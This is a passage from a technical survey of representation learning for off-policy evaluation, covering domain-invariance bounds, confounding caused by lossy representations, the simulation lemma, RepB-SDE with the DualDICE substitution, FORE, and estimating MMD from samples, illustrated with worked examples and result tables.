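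Now let $\phi$ add 1 to the logged inputs and subtract 1 from the new ones. Both feature distributions are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they match. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the features in the log and to the lower half in the new data. At each feature value, any classifier that uses these features is wrong on exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no errors on the log is wrong on every new input, and $\eta=1$.

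They also prove a lower limit that applies to any representation. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits. If the distance between the label distributions is at least the distance between the feature distributions, then

$$\mathrm{err}_p+\mathrm{err}_q\ge\tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\bigr)^2.$$

The proof uses the data-processing inequality. Because predictions are computed from features, the prediction distributions can't differ more than the feature distributions do. If the true label distributions differ more than the feature distributions, some predictions must be wrong.

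Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of the logged trials and would succeed in 90% under a new policy. If the features have the same distribution under both policies, the formula gives a total error of at least 0.27. The total is in fact at least 0.8, because the model predicts success in the same share $s$ of cases under both policies. Its error is therefore at least $|s-0.1|$ on the log and at least $|0.9-s|$ under the new policy, and these sum to at least 0.8 for any $s$. The model also predicts no improvement, though detecting one is often the reason for evaluating a policy.

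Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower limit is zero in their example, because half the labels are 1 in both sets. Matching label distributions therefore don't guarantee success. They also trained adversarial networks on pairs of digit-image datasets with different label distributions. Accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy on the labelled dataset kept rising. The lower limit would explain this decline, but so might ordinary overfitting.

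### Support and invertibility

A developer can't always notice the problem by inspecting the new inputs, as an example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows. The inputs are points in a square centred at the origin, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half. The logged points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the new points fill the other two.

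A representation can keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. Either choice gives the logged and new points the same feature distribution, and either allows perfect predictions on the log, where every upper point is on the left. On the new points, the vertical coordinate still gives perfect predictions, but the horizontal one gives the wrong label every time. No amount of logged labels and unlabelled new points can show which representation is right.

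They also object that matching the distributions is often unnecessary, because a model can do well under a new policy if the log contains enough examples of everything the policy encounters, even in very different proportions. Their bound therefore penalises only features that are scarce in the log. Where the logged feature density is at least a threshold $\epsilon$, the bound weights the logged errors by $q_\phi/p_\phi$. Elsewhere it uses a weight of 1 and adds $M$ times the extra probability the new policy puts there. The third term is $\eta$, which they label unobservable.

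In the two-state example, with the states as features and $M=1$, neither state counts as scarce at a threshold of 0.05. The bound is then 0.45, which is the exact error under the new policy. But each logged visit to B gets a weight of 11, so an estimate from few visits would be noisy. At a threshold of 0.1, B counts as scarce and the bound rises to 0.86.

They tested the objection by removing some digits from the new dataset while keeping all ten in the labelled one. The labelled data then covered everything in the new data, so ordinary training should have worked well. Adversarial matching did steadily worse as they removed more digits. However, when they refitted a classifier to the new labels using the same features, it was nearly as accurate as one trained entirely on those labels. One possible explanation is that matching placed labelled images of a missing digit, such as 0, among new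 images of another digit, such as 5. Because the new data has no 0s, a refitted classifier can label all of those new images 5, but the original classifier has also learned from the labelled 0s.

### Confounding created by the representation

A representation that merges severely and mildly ill patients can reverse the sign of an estimated treatment effect. Suppose half the patients have a severe illness and half a mild one. Without treatment, 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild cases recover, and treatment raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

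If $\phi$ discards severity, treated and untreated patients look identical and the feature distance is zero. But 54% of the treated patients recover, compared with 76% of the untreated, so the treatment appears to reduce recovery by 22 percentage points. More data would not correct this error, and a balancing penalty favors discarding severity because severity distinguishes the two groups.

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) named and formalised this problem in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*. The usual assumption that nothing relevant is missing holds for the records, which include severity, but fails for the features. A representation can safely discard noise, or factors that influence the doctors' choice but not the outcome. The paper lists 19 estimation methods based on representations or matching, and only two of them encourage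 invertibility, although the theory behind many of the others requires it.

They propose measuring how much information about the treatment decision the representation loses. For each feature vector, they compare the odds of treatment given the full record with the odds given only the features, and take the largest ratio in either direction, $\Gamma$. In the example above, the odds are 9 for severe cases, 1/9 for mild cases and 1 given only the features, so $\Gamma=9$. Their formulas then bound the treatment effect between −57 and +32 points. This range contains the true effect of +10 but is too wide to determine its sign, so a policy that uses it would defer the decision.

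In a simulation that compressed two patient characteristics into one feature, a plain network chose the wrong treatment for 30.8% of people. Deferring uncertain cases reduced the error rate on the remaining decisions by 12.9 percentage points. The range can be wider than necessary, because $\Gamma$ also increases when $\phi$ discards something that affects the treatment but not the outcome.

### A merge that is harmless only under the old policy

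In reinforcement learning, whether a merge is harmful depends on the policy. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state example. From $s_1$, the agent reaches $s_2$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $s_3$ with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon<1/4$. In both $s_2$ and $s_3$, it can take its usual action or a rare one. The rare action earns $+2$ in $s_2$ and $-2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$. The representation merges $s_2$ and $s_3$, so the policy must treat them alike.

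Let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose the old policy takes the rare action with probability 0.001. That action adds 0.002 to the expected reward in $s_2$ and subtracts 0.02 in $s_3$. The two states have almost the same value, so merging them seems reasonable. In 1,000 runs, the agent tries the rare action about once, and nine times out of ten this happens in $s_2$, where it earns $+2$. An agent that learns from this and always takes the rare action will earn $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$ on average, before discounting. If it could tell the states apart, it could take the rare action only in $s_2$.

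Here the new policy doesn't change the proportions of $s_2$ and $s_3$, so enough data from the old policy would show that the rare action's average reward is −0.2. If the new policy also acted differently in $s_1$ and reached $s_3$ 30% of the time, that average would be $0.7\times2-0.3\times20=-4.6$, but the old data would still give −0.2, however many runs they contained. The difference comes from the changed mix of states that share a feature vector, which is what $\eta$ measures.

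Separate features for the two states would solve the problem, but Delgrange and colleagues point out that the old policy's data give the agent no incentive to learn them. They instead limit how much the policy can change, as described earlier.

### Reconstruction, reweighting and shared structure

A common remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the input from its features and to penalise reconstruction errors. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, representations closer to invertible have a smaller $\eta$. Experiments by Melnychuk and colleagues provide some evidence. The table shows how often each network chose a treatment other than the best one.

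| Data | Plain network | With Wasserstein penalty | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 inputs, 1 feature | 30.8% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| Simulated, 2 inputs, 2 features | 9.8% | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| IHDP, 25 inputs, 25 features | 2.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Digit images, 785 inputs, 78 features | 11.0% | 31.2% | 11.6% |

Reconstruction clearly helped only in the second row, where the features could hold all the information. The Wasserstein penalty helped on IHDP but nearly tripled the error rate on the images. A reconstruction loss also averages over the logged inputs, so a network can drop a small or rare detail with little increase in the loss, even if that detail matters under the new policy.

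Invertibility alone doesn't make balancing helpful either. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, find that balancing also relies on the assumption that outcomes or treatment effects vary little among the kinds of patients who nearly all receive the same treatment.

In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) aim for a representation that merges two observations only if they show the same underlying state, such as a robot arm in the same position against two backgrounds. They replay the same actions in several environments and use an MMD loss to match the resulting features. Since mapping every observation to the same vector would also minimise this loss, they add a reconstruction loss and a loss that pushes apart the features of randomly chosen observations.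 On a simulated robot arm, their method performed 50% better than the baselines in unseen environments. It requires nearly deterministic transitions and the ability to replay actions, which a fixed log doesn't allow.

Another response is to learn weights for the logged examples. In a 2018 paper, Johansson and colleagues proved that with such weights, the error approaches the lowest their model class can achieve as the dataset grows, provided the density ratio has a finite second moment. But the theorem assumes an invertible representation, which they did not enforce in their experiments.

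Without invertibility, weights that depend only on the features can't correct a harmful merge. Weighting each logged example by $q_\phi/p_\phi$ turns $p$ into the intermediate distribution $r$, which removes the first part of the change in error but leaves $\eta$ unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, the features already match, so every weight is 1 and weighting has no effect. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) shows that such weights suffice when the expected loss doesn't depend on the input once the features are known.

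*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that the two distributions share some structure, instead of requiring them to be close. It assumes that at least one of a set of candidate representations keeps the information needed to classify the logged data, places every new input near some logged input, and places logged and new inputs close together only if they have the same best label. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses that representation then approaches the lowest possible error on the new data as the log grows, even if the original inputs don't overlap at all.

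The developer still has to find that representation. Sometimes the logged labels are enough to rule out all the bad candidates, and sometimes unlabelled new inputs are enough, by showing which candidates place those inputs far from the logged ones. In cases like the square, only labels from the new distribution can rule out the bad candidates. The version published in 2026 bounds how many such labels are needed, using a measure of the candidate set's complexity called the distance dimension, for both linear maps and neural networks. For a policy, getting new labels requires real trials, so this approach reduces the number of trials but may not eliminate them.

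### Are ordinary network layers one-to-one?

Many individual layers are not one-to-one. A ReLU layer merges all inputs for which every unit outputs zero, and layer normalisation merges vectors that differ only by an added constant. When inputs are continuous, a layer with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions must merge some inputs, because no continuous map from a region of a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is one-to-one.

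Language models are different because their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard decoder-only transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives every prompt a different final feature vector, and that any finite number of gradient steps preserves this property. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their feature vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero, and some choice of weights separates the prompts, so it isn't zero everywhere. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with identical features. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states at every position.

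*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise describes transformers as non-invertible on arbitrary inputs but language models as invertible on the restricted inputs they receive. Whether the representations in robot policies are invertible remains open. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem, and their theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

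Being one-to-one on a finite set is also a weak property. Taking the dot product of each input vector with a random vector almost surely gives every input in a finite set a different number, but nearby numbers may belong to completely different inputs. The bound needs an inverse that doesn't magnify small differences too much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in the test were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. If the error differed by 1 between the closest pair at the first layer, $B_\phi$ would have to be at least 1,000 there.

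Making a representation invertible can also move the problem from $\eta$ to $B_\phi$. If $\phi$ divided $x_2$ by 1,000 instead of discarding it, as it did with the brightness in the lamp example, $\eta$ would be zero. But a developer who didn't know $B_\phi$ would see a feature distance of only 0.001.

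## Extending the bound from one decision to a sequence

The bound compares features under two distributions, so computing it requires samples from both. With one decision per patient, we can sample from $q$ by applying the new treatment policy to the logged patients, because the policy doesn't change who comes to the clinic. With a sequence of decisions, this works only for the first step, because later states depend on earlier actions. In the two-state example, the new policy spends 90% of its time in B, but applying it to the logged states gives a sample with only 8% in B.

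Running the policy inside the learned model also produces samples, but they follow the model's occupancy distribution, which may differ from $q$ if the model is wrong. A bound for sequences therefore has to express the error in a policy's value as an average over $q$ and then find the feature distance without sampling $q$.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma converts errors in a model's individual predictions into an error in a policy's return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected return from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\hat V(s)$ its expected return in the model. Let $r$ and $\hat r$ be the true and predicted average rewards, and $T$ and $\hat T$ the true and predicted distributions of the next state. Finally, let $J$ and $\hat J$ be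 the true and predicted returns from the start of a run, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put them on a per-step scale. Then

$$J-\hat J=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim q}\Bigl[r-\hat r+\gamma\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[\hat V(s')]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

To prove this, start with the first step, where

$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a_0}\bigl[r-\hat r+\gamma\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[\hat V]\bigr)\bigr].$$

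Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T[\hat V]$ splits the right-hand side into the expression in the lemma and a remainder, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T[V-\hat V]$. The remainder is the same difference in value one step later, in a state that the real environment produced. Repeating the argument gives the lemma's expression at every step $t$ with weight $\gamma^t$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into an average over $q$.

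If true and predicted rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the total variation bound gives

$$|J-\hat J|\le\mathbb{E}_q[f],\qquad f(s,a)=|r-\hat r|+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(T,\hat T).$$

Lee and colleagues use this version, except that they also measure the reward error in total variation, and their proof has a transition constant twice as large.

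The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, and no smaller factor would give a valid bound. Suppose every real run earns a reward of 1 at each step, and the model's only mistake is to predict that the first action leads to a state with no further reward. The first step makes up a share $1-\gamma$ of the occupancy, so the bound is $\gamma$. The true per-step return is 1 and the predicted one is $1-\gamma$, so they differ by exactly $\gamma$.

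The lemma is more often stated with a limit on the error in every state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them perfectly, and its transition error is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the standard bound is $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.02$ it equals 1.98, although the error can't exceed 1. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a further share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead track how much probability the real and simulated state distributions still share, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives the tightest possible bound,

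$$1-\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is 0.66 here. But a developer can't use it without a limit on the error in every state, including states that the log never visits.

We could also try to replace $q$ with $p$ by comparing the two policies' actions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on the data and another for the divergence between the policies. The total variation between the policies' state distributions is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation between their actions in the logged states. If the new policy in the two-state example chooses "go" with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, this bound is 0.74, while the actual shift is 0.39. If it always chooses "go", the bound is 8.2, which is uninformative. According to the survey, errors compound in the same way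 inside a learned model, which is why some methods run their models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) addresses the mismatch between $p$ and $q$ by changing how the model is trained. Its method searches for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong, and trains the model to reduce that error. In the paper's experiments, this lowered the prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, the paper's data-selection algorithm chooses which real transitions to collect next, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

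### Representation Balancing MDPs

Liu and colleagues extended the treatment-effect bound to sequences in 2018. They consider undiscounted runs of $H$ steps with a finite set of actions. The policy $\pi$ under study is deterministic, and the features describe only the state. They bound the squared error in the policy's value separately for each starting state, because a doctor may need the value for one patient, and then average over starting states.

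Since $\pi$ is deterministic, each logged run that has matched it at every step before $t$ either matches again at step $t$ or deviates. The factual distribution $F_t$ describes the features of the state at step $t$ in the runs that match, and the counterfactual distribution $C_t$ describes them in the runs that deviate. If doctors depart from $\pi$ mainly when a patient is very ill, severe cases will make up a larger share of $C_t$ than of $F_t$.

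Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[(\hat V-V)^2\bigr]\le2H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}[\ell_t\mid\text{match up to }t]+B_{\phi,t}\,\mathrm{IPM}_{G_t}(F_t,C_t)\Bigr].$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the squared error in the predicted reward plus the squared error in the predicted value of the next state. The factor $2H$ appears because the simulation lemma expresses the error in value as a sum of $2H$ terms, and the square of that sum is at most $2H$ times the sum of the squares.

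The distance appears in the bound because we need the loss for $\pi$'s action in all the runs that have matched so far, but the log records the outcome of that action only in runs that match again. The single-decision bound transfers the loss from the matching runs to the deviating ones, which adds $B_{\phi,t}$ times the distance to the bound. The same argument then applies at step $t+1$, starting from the next states of the matching runs. The constant $B_{\phi,t}$ has to cover the value error at the following step as well as the loss at step $t$, so it is even harder to know than the constant for a single decision.

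The theorem relies on runs that match $\pi$ at every step, and these quickly become scarce. Liu and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, a simulated task with two actions in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The logging policy acted at random 20% of the time. Half of those random actions would match $\pi$ anyway, so the two policies agreed on about 90% of steps. The share of runs that still match after 50 steps is

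$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005,$$

or about 5 of the 1,024 runs in the log. After 66 steps, the expected number is below one, and the runs lasted about 190 steps on average.

Liu and colleagues therefore add the model's ordinary loss on all the logged data to the training objective. The table shows the root mean squared error in the policy's average value.

| Task and average run length | Full method | Without the loss on all data | Ordinary model | Importance sampling |
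|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 190 steps | 0.41 | 41.8 | 0.75 | 194.5 |
| CartPole, 23 steps | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.86 |
| Mountain Car, 150 steps | 12.3 | 72.6 | 17.2 | 149.7 |

Training without the loss on all the data was far worse than fitting an ordinary model on the long tasks, but it did no harm on the short task. If the agreement rate on the short task were again 90%, about 90 runs would still match at the end. On a simulator of HIV treatment, the full method's relative error was 0.062, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary model.

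These results provide little evidence about balancing itself. Liu and colleagues report that the distance penalty had less effect than giving extra weight to the matching runs, and the experimental design may explain why. The logging policy was the evaluated policy with random actions mixed in at a fixed rate, so it was equally likely to deviate in every state. Runs that match at step $t$ therefore have the same distribution of states as runs that deviate at that step. The true distance between $F_t$ and $C_t$ is then zero for any representation, so the penalty could respond only to sampling noise.

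### RepB-SDE and the DualDICE substitution

Lee and colleagues avoid the need for matching runs by comparing occupancy distributions. They call their framework RepB-SDE, short for "representation balancing with stationary distribution estimation". Its representation takes a state-action pair as input, so the policy can be random and the actions continuous. Their Theorem 4.2 combines the simulation lemma with the single-decision bound:

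$$|J-\hat J|\le\mathbb{E}_q[f]\le\mathbb{E}_p[f]+B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

The conditions on $\phi$ and $B_\phi$ are the same as for a single decision. The log can come from any mixture of policies, and the developer doesn't need to know their action probabilities.

The distance still involves $q_\phi$, which we can't sample. To remove it, Lee and colleagues borrow a second change of variables from Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, who had used it to estimate the density ratio $q/p$. For a test function $g$, let $\nu(z)$ be the expected discounted sum of $g$ over a run of the new policy that starts from the input with features $z$. In other words, $\nu$ is a value function with $g$ as the reward, so

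$$g(z)=\nu(z)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(z')\mid z].$$

Here $z'$ is the feature vector of the next state-action pair, in which the environment determines the state and the new policy chooses the action. When we average $g$ over $q$, nearly everything cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[g]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(z_t)-\gamma\,\nu(z_{t+1})\bigr]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(z_0)].$$

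The term subtracted at each step is the term added at the next, so only the first one remains. The distance becomes

$$\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi)=\sup_{\nu\in\mathcal F}\Bigl|(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(z_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\nu(z)-\gamma\,\nu(z')\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where $\mathcal F$ contains the function $\nu$ for each $g$ in $G$. For any given $\nu$, we can estimate the right-hand side from initial states, logged transitions and actions drawn from the new policy at those states. No one has to run the policy.

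In the two-state example, let $g$ be 1 in B and 0 in A, so its average is the share of time spent in B. An agent in B stays there, so $\nu(\text{B})=1/(1-0.9)=10$. Choosing "go" in A leads to B one step later, so $\nu(\text{A, go})=9$. Staying in A delays this by another step, so $\nu(\text{A, stay})=8.1$. The new policy starts with "go", so its share of time in B is $(1-0.9)\times9=0.9$. The average of $\nu(z)-\gamma\nu(z')$ over the log is 0.083, which is the logging policy's share. The difference is 0.817, as expected.

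### A function class chosen for convenience

We could calculate $\nu$ in this example only because we knew the environment. In general, $\mathcal F$ depends on the unknown transitions as well as on $G$ and the policy, so a developer can't work out which functions it contains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\mathcal F$ from $G$ is difficult, and note that the bound remains valid if $\mathcal F$ is rich enough. They then take $\mathcal F$ to be the unit ball of a kernel's function space because this gives a closed formula, so the constant has to compensate for any mismatch.

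The formula is easiest to understand through a mixture distribution, $m_\phi$. With probability $1-\gamma$, draw an initial state, let the new policy choose an action, and compute the features of the pair. With probability $\gamma$, draw a logged transition, let the new policy choose an action in the next state, and compute the features of that pair. The expression inside the supremum is then the average of $\nu$ under $m_\phi$ minus its average under $p_\phi$, so the supremum over the unit ball is the MMD between these two distributions:

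$$D=\mathrm{MMD}(p_\phi,m_\phi).$$

The usual closed-form formula for MMD therefore applies. Lee and colleagues write it with six kernel terms because they treat the two parts of the mixture separately.

$D$ measures how far the logged distribution $p$ moves when the new policy chooses one action. This update leaves only the occupancy distribution $q$ unchanged, so $D$ is zero when $p=q$. But $D$ is not the MMD between $p_\phi$ and $q_\phi$, and its size doesn't directly measure how far apart $p$ and $q$ are.

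The constant therefore has to account for everything that happens after that one action. In Theorem 4.3, Lee and colleagues define $B_\phi$ as the norm of the cumulative error

$$f_{\text{cum}}(z)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,z_0=z\Bigr],$$

where the new policy is run in the real environment from $z$. They assume that this function belongs to the kernel's function space. An error that varies smoothly with the features doesn't guarantee that the cumulative error does too, because similar inputs can lead to very different runs. Even a constant error grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when accumulated, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

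The two-state example shows how loose the bound can be here. We treat "A, go", "A, stay" and B as three inputs, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise.

| | A, go | A, stay | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log, $p$ | 0.009 | 0.908 | 0.083 |
| Share of the mixture, $m$ | 0.917 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Model's error, $f$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Cumulative error, $f_{\text{cum}}$ | 4.51 | 4.07 | 5 |

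B's share is the same in $p$ and $m$, although the new policy spends 90% of its time there. The two rows differ only in the action in A. The distance $D$ is 1.28 and the norm of the cumulative error is 7.87, so the bound on the error under the new policy is $0.05+10.1$, while the actual error is 0.45. Subtracting the best constant from the cumulative error reduces the norm to 0.66 and the bound to 0.90, which is still twice the actual error.

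Theorem 4.3 also replaces the averages with estimates from $n$ samples and adds a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. It requires a universal kernel, one whose function space can approximate any continuous function. Its proof treats the model and the representation as fixed before the samples are drawn, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a model trained on the same log.

For training, Lee and colleagues minimise

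$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[\log\hat R(r\mid\phi(s,a))+\log\hat T(s'\mid\phi(s,a))\bigr]+\alpha\,\hat D,$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted distribution of rewards and $\hat D$ is the estimate of $D$. The first part is the usual maximum-likelihood objective, which reduces a KL divergence instead of the total variation in the theorem. The weight $\alpha$ replaces the unknown $B_\phi$, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary model. A related objective also penalises the policy.

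Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of substitution without discounting. Their version of $\nu$ adds up how far $g$ exceeds its long-run average, and they take the next state from a learned model. They face the same problem with the function class, so they search over neural networks, which they assume can represent every function they need. If that assumption holds, the search can only overestimate the distance, so the bound stays valid. They then have to add a penalty for the learned model's errors.

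### The evaluation experiments

Lee and colleagues compared RepB-SDE with an ordinary maximum-likelihood model and with the 2018 method on three simulated tasks.

| | CartPole | Acrobot | HIV simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Logged runs, up to 200 steps each | 200 | 200 | 50 |

In each task, they trained a deterministic policy and collected data with an $\epsilon$-greedy version of it, which acts at random with probability $\epsilon$. They used five values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and repeated each experiment 200 times. They measured the squared error in the policy's estimated value for individual starting states, over runs of up to 1,000 steps, and divided it by the maximum-likelihood model's error.

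RepB-SDE had a significantly lower error than the maximum-likelihood model and beat the 2018 method in most cases. The 2018 method's advantage hardly grew as $\epsilon$ rose, although the two policies then differ more and balancing should help more. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the runs the 2018 method has to reject. At $\epsilon=0.9$ in CartPole, the policies agree on 55% of steps, so on average fewer than one of the 200 runs would still match after ten steps. The random actions again occurred at a fixed rate, so the true distance in the 2018 penalty was also zero throughout.

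In their experiments, Lee and colleagues departed from the theory by using features of the state alone, to make the comparison with the 2018 method direct. The new policy enters the formula for $D$ only through the actions it chooses in the initial and next states, so if the features ignore actions, the penalty is the same for every policy. In the two-state example it would be zero, because $p$ and $m$ contain the same share of B. As described, the penalty could not correct for the policy being evaluated, and the lower error probably had another cause, such as a general benefit from regularising the features.

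They also used the dot product of two feature vectors as the kernel, to avoid tuning a kernel's width. This kernel isn't universal, and with it $D$ compares only the average feature vectors. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each task and each value of $\epsilon$, from five values between 0.001 and 10. The best values were mostly 0.001 or 0.01 for CartPole and 1 or 10 for Acrobot, so a weight that works on one task may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 on another. The paper gives no rule for choosing $\alpha$ without knowing the policy's true value.

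### What later work on off-policy evaluation found

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Lee and colleagues also compared their models with fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't model the environment. It fits a network to predict the return from each state-action pair, using the reward plus $\gamma$ times the network's own prediction for the next pair as the target. They found model-based methods more robust than fitted Q-evaluation as $\epsilon$ increased.

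Fitted Q-evaluation has done better in larger comparisons. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested a wide range of estimators under common conditions, 33 by the count of *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The survey reports that fitted Q-evaluation did surprisingly well in that study for such a simple method. It also seemed to perform best overall on a later benchmark, DOPE, although every method there fell short.

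Methods that use the DualDICE substitution to estimate density ratios, its original purpose, have had mixed results. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021) introduced a variant that beat DualDICE on simulated robots. In a harder test with a tenth as much data and more random actions, an ordinary deep value-learning method did best in every environment. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) left DualDICE-type methods out of its comparison because their performance was unsatisfactory. Neither result directly tests RepB-SDE, which uses the substitution to calculate a penalty and never estimates a ratio.

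Learned representations can help evaluation without balancing. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, train an encoder to reflect a measure of behavioural similarity between state-action pairs that is designed for the policy under evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation had lower error on the encoded data than with other ways of learning representations. The encoding also made fitted Q-evaluation much less likely to diverge under distribution shift.

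van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, address the function-class problem directly. Ratio methods such as DualDICE need a class of test functions rich enough to detect when an estimated ratio is wrong, and van der Laan and Kallus call one common form of this condition quite restrictive. Their own method, FORE, has no separate class of test functions. It starts from a guess at the ratio $q/p$, weights the log by it, lets the new policy take over for one action, mixes in the initial states, and fits a new ratio to the result. It then repeats the process.

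With a ratio of 1 everywhere, the first round of this process produces the mixture $m$ from RepB-SDE. RepB-SDE measures the distance moved in that round, whereas FORE continues until the distribution settles at $q$. In the two-state example, the second round gives 0.1 for "A, go" and 0.9 for B, which is exactly $q$. In general, van der Laan and Kallus prove that each exact round multiplies the KL divergence from $q$ by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the divergence at least halves every 69 rounds. When FORE has to fit the ratio, its function class mainly needs to represent or closely approximate the true ratio.

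FORE still needs the log to cover the inputs that the new policy visits. If the logging policy never chose "go", there would be no ratio to estimate for that action. For such cases, van der Laan and Kallus propose a version that counts only the reward earned before the policy first reaches an uncovered input. When rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value.

Choosing settings such as $\alpha$ remains difficult. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that we can't directly measure the error in a predicted return from held-out transitions. We can compare the prediction for one pair with the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next, but the squared difference includes random variation from the next state. The amount of variation depends on the candidate prediction,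 so the candidate with the smallest squared difference may not be the best. Their method instead multiplies the unsquared difference by a test function and averages, which cancels this noise. The test functions are the differences between candidates. Their guarantees compare the selected candidate with the best one available. A developer could use this method to choose among predicted returns from models trained with different values of $\alpha$, but if all of those models are poor, the selected one will be too.

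## Estimating the discrepancy from samples

The distances so far have been between exact distributions, but a developer only has samples. Suppose we have $n$ feature vectors from $p_\phi$ and $n$ from $q_\phi$. (In RepB-SDE, the second sample comes from the mixture $m_\phi$ instead.) The plug-in estimate is the distance between the two empirical distributions, each of which gives probability $1/n$ to every point in its sample.

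An error bound needs an upper limit on the true distance, so underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. For any integral probability metric, the plug-in estimate is at least the true distance on average. The test function that best separates the true distributions gives a sample difference that equals the true distance on average. The plug-in estimate is the largest sample difference over all the test functions, so it is at least as large.

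### Why total variation can't be estimated this way

Two samples from continuous distributions almost surely have no points in common. The event "the input is in the first sample" then has probability 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the estimated total variation is 1 at any sample size, even if the two policies are identical.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a theorem by Devroye and Györfi that, for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution for which the estimate is wrong by more than 1/4 in total variation at every sample size. Guaranteeing a smaller error therefore requires assumptions, such as a known finite set of states. We can estimate Ding's slope-limited distance without such assumptions, but it is only a lower bound on total variation.

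### The sampling error of MMD

The plug-in estimate of the squared MMD replaces the three expectations in its formula with averages over all pairs of sampled points. The averages within each sample include terms that compare a point with itself, which makes the estimate too high on average. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) also gives an unbiased estimate, which leaves these terms out and can be negative.

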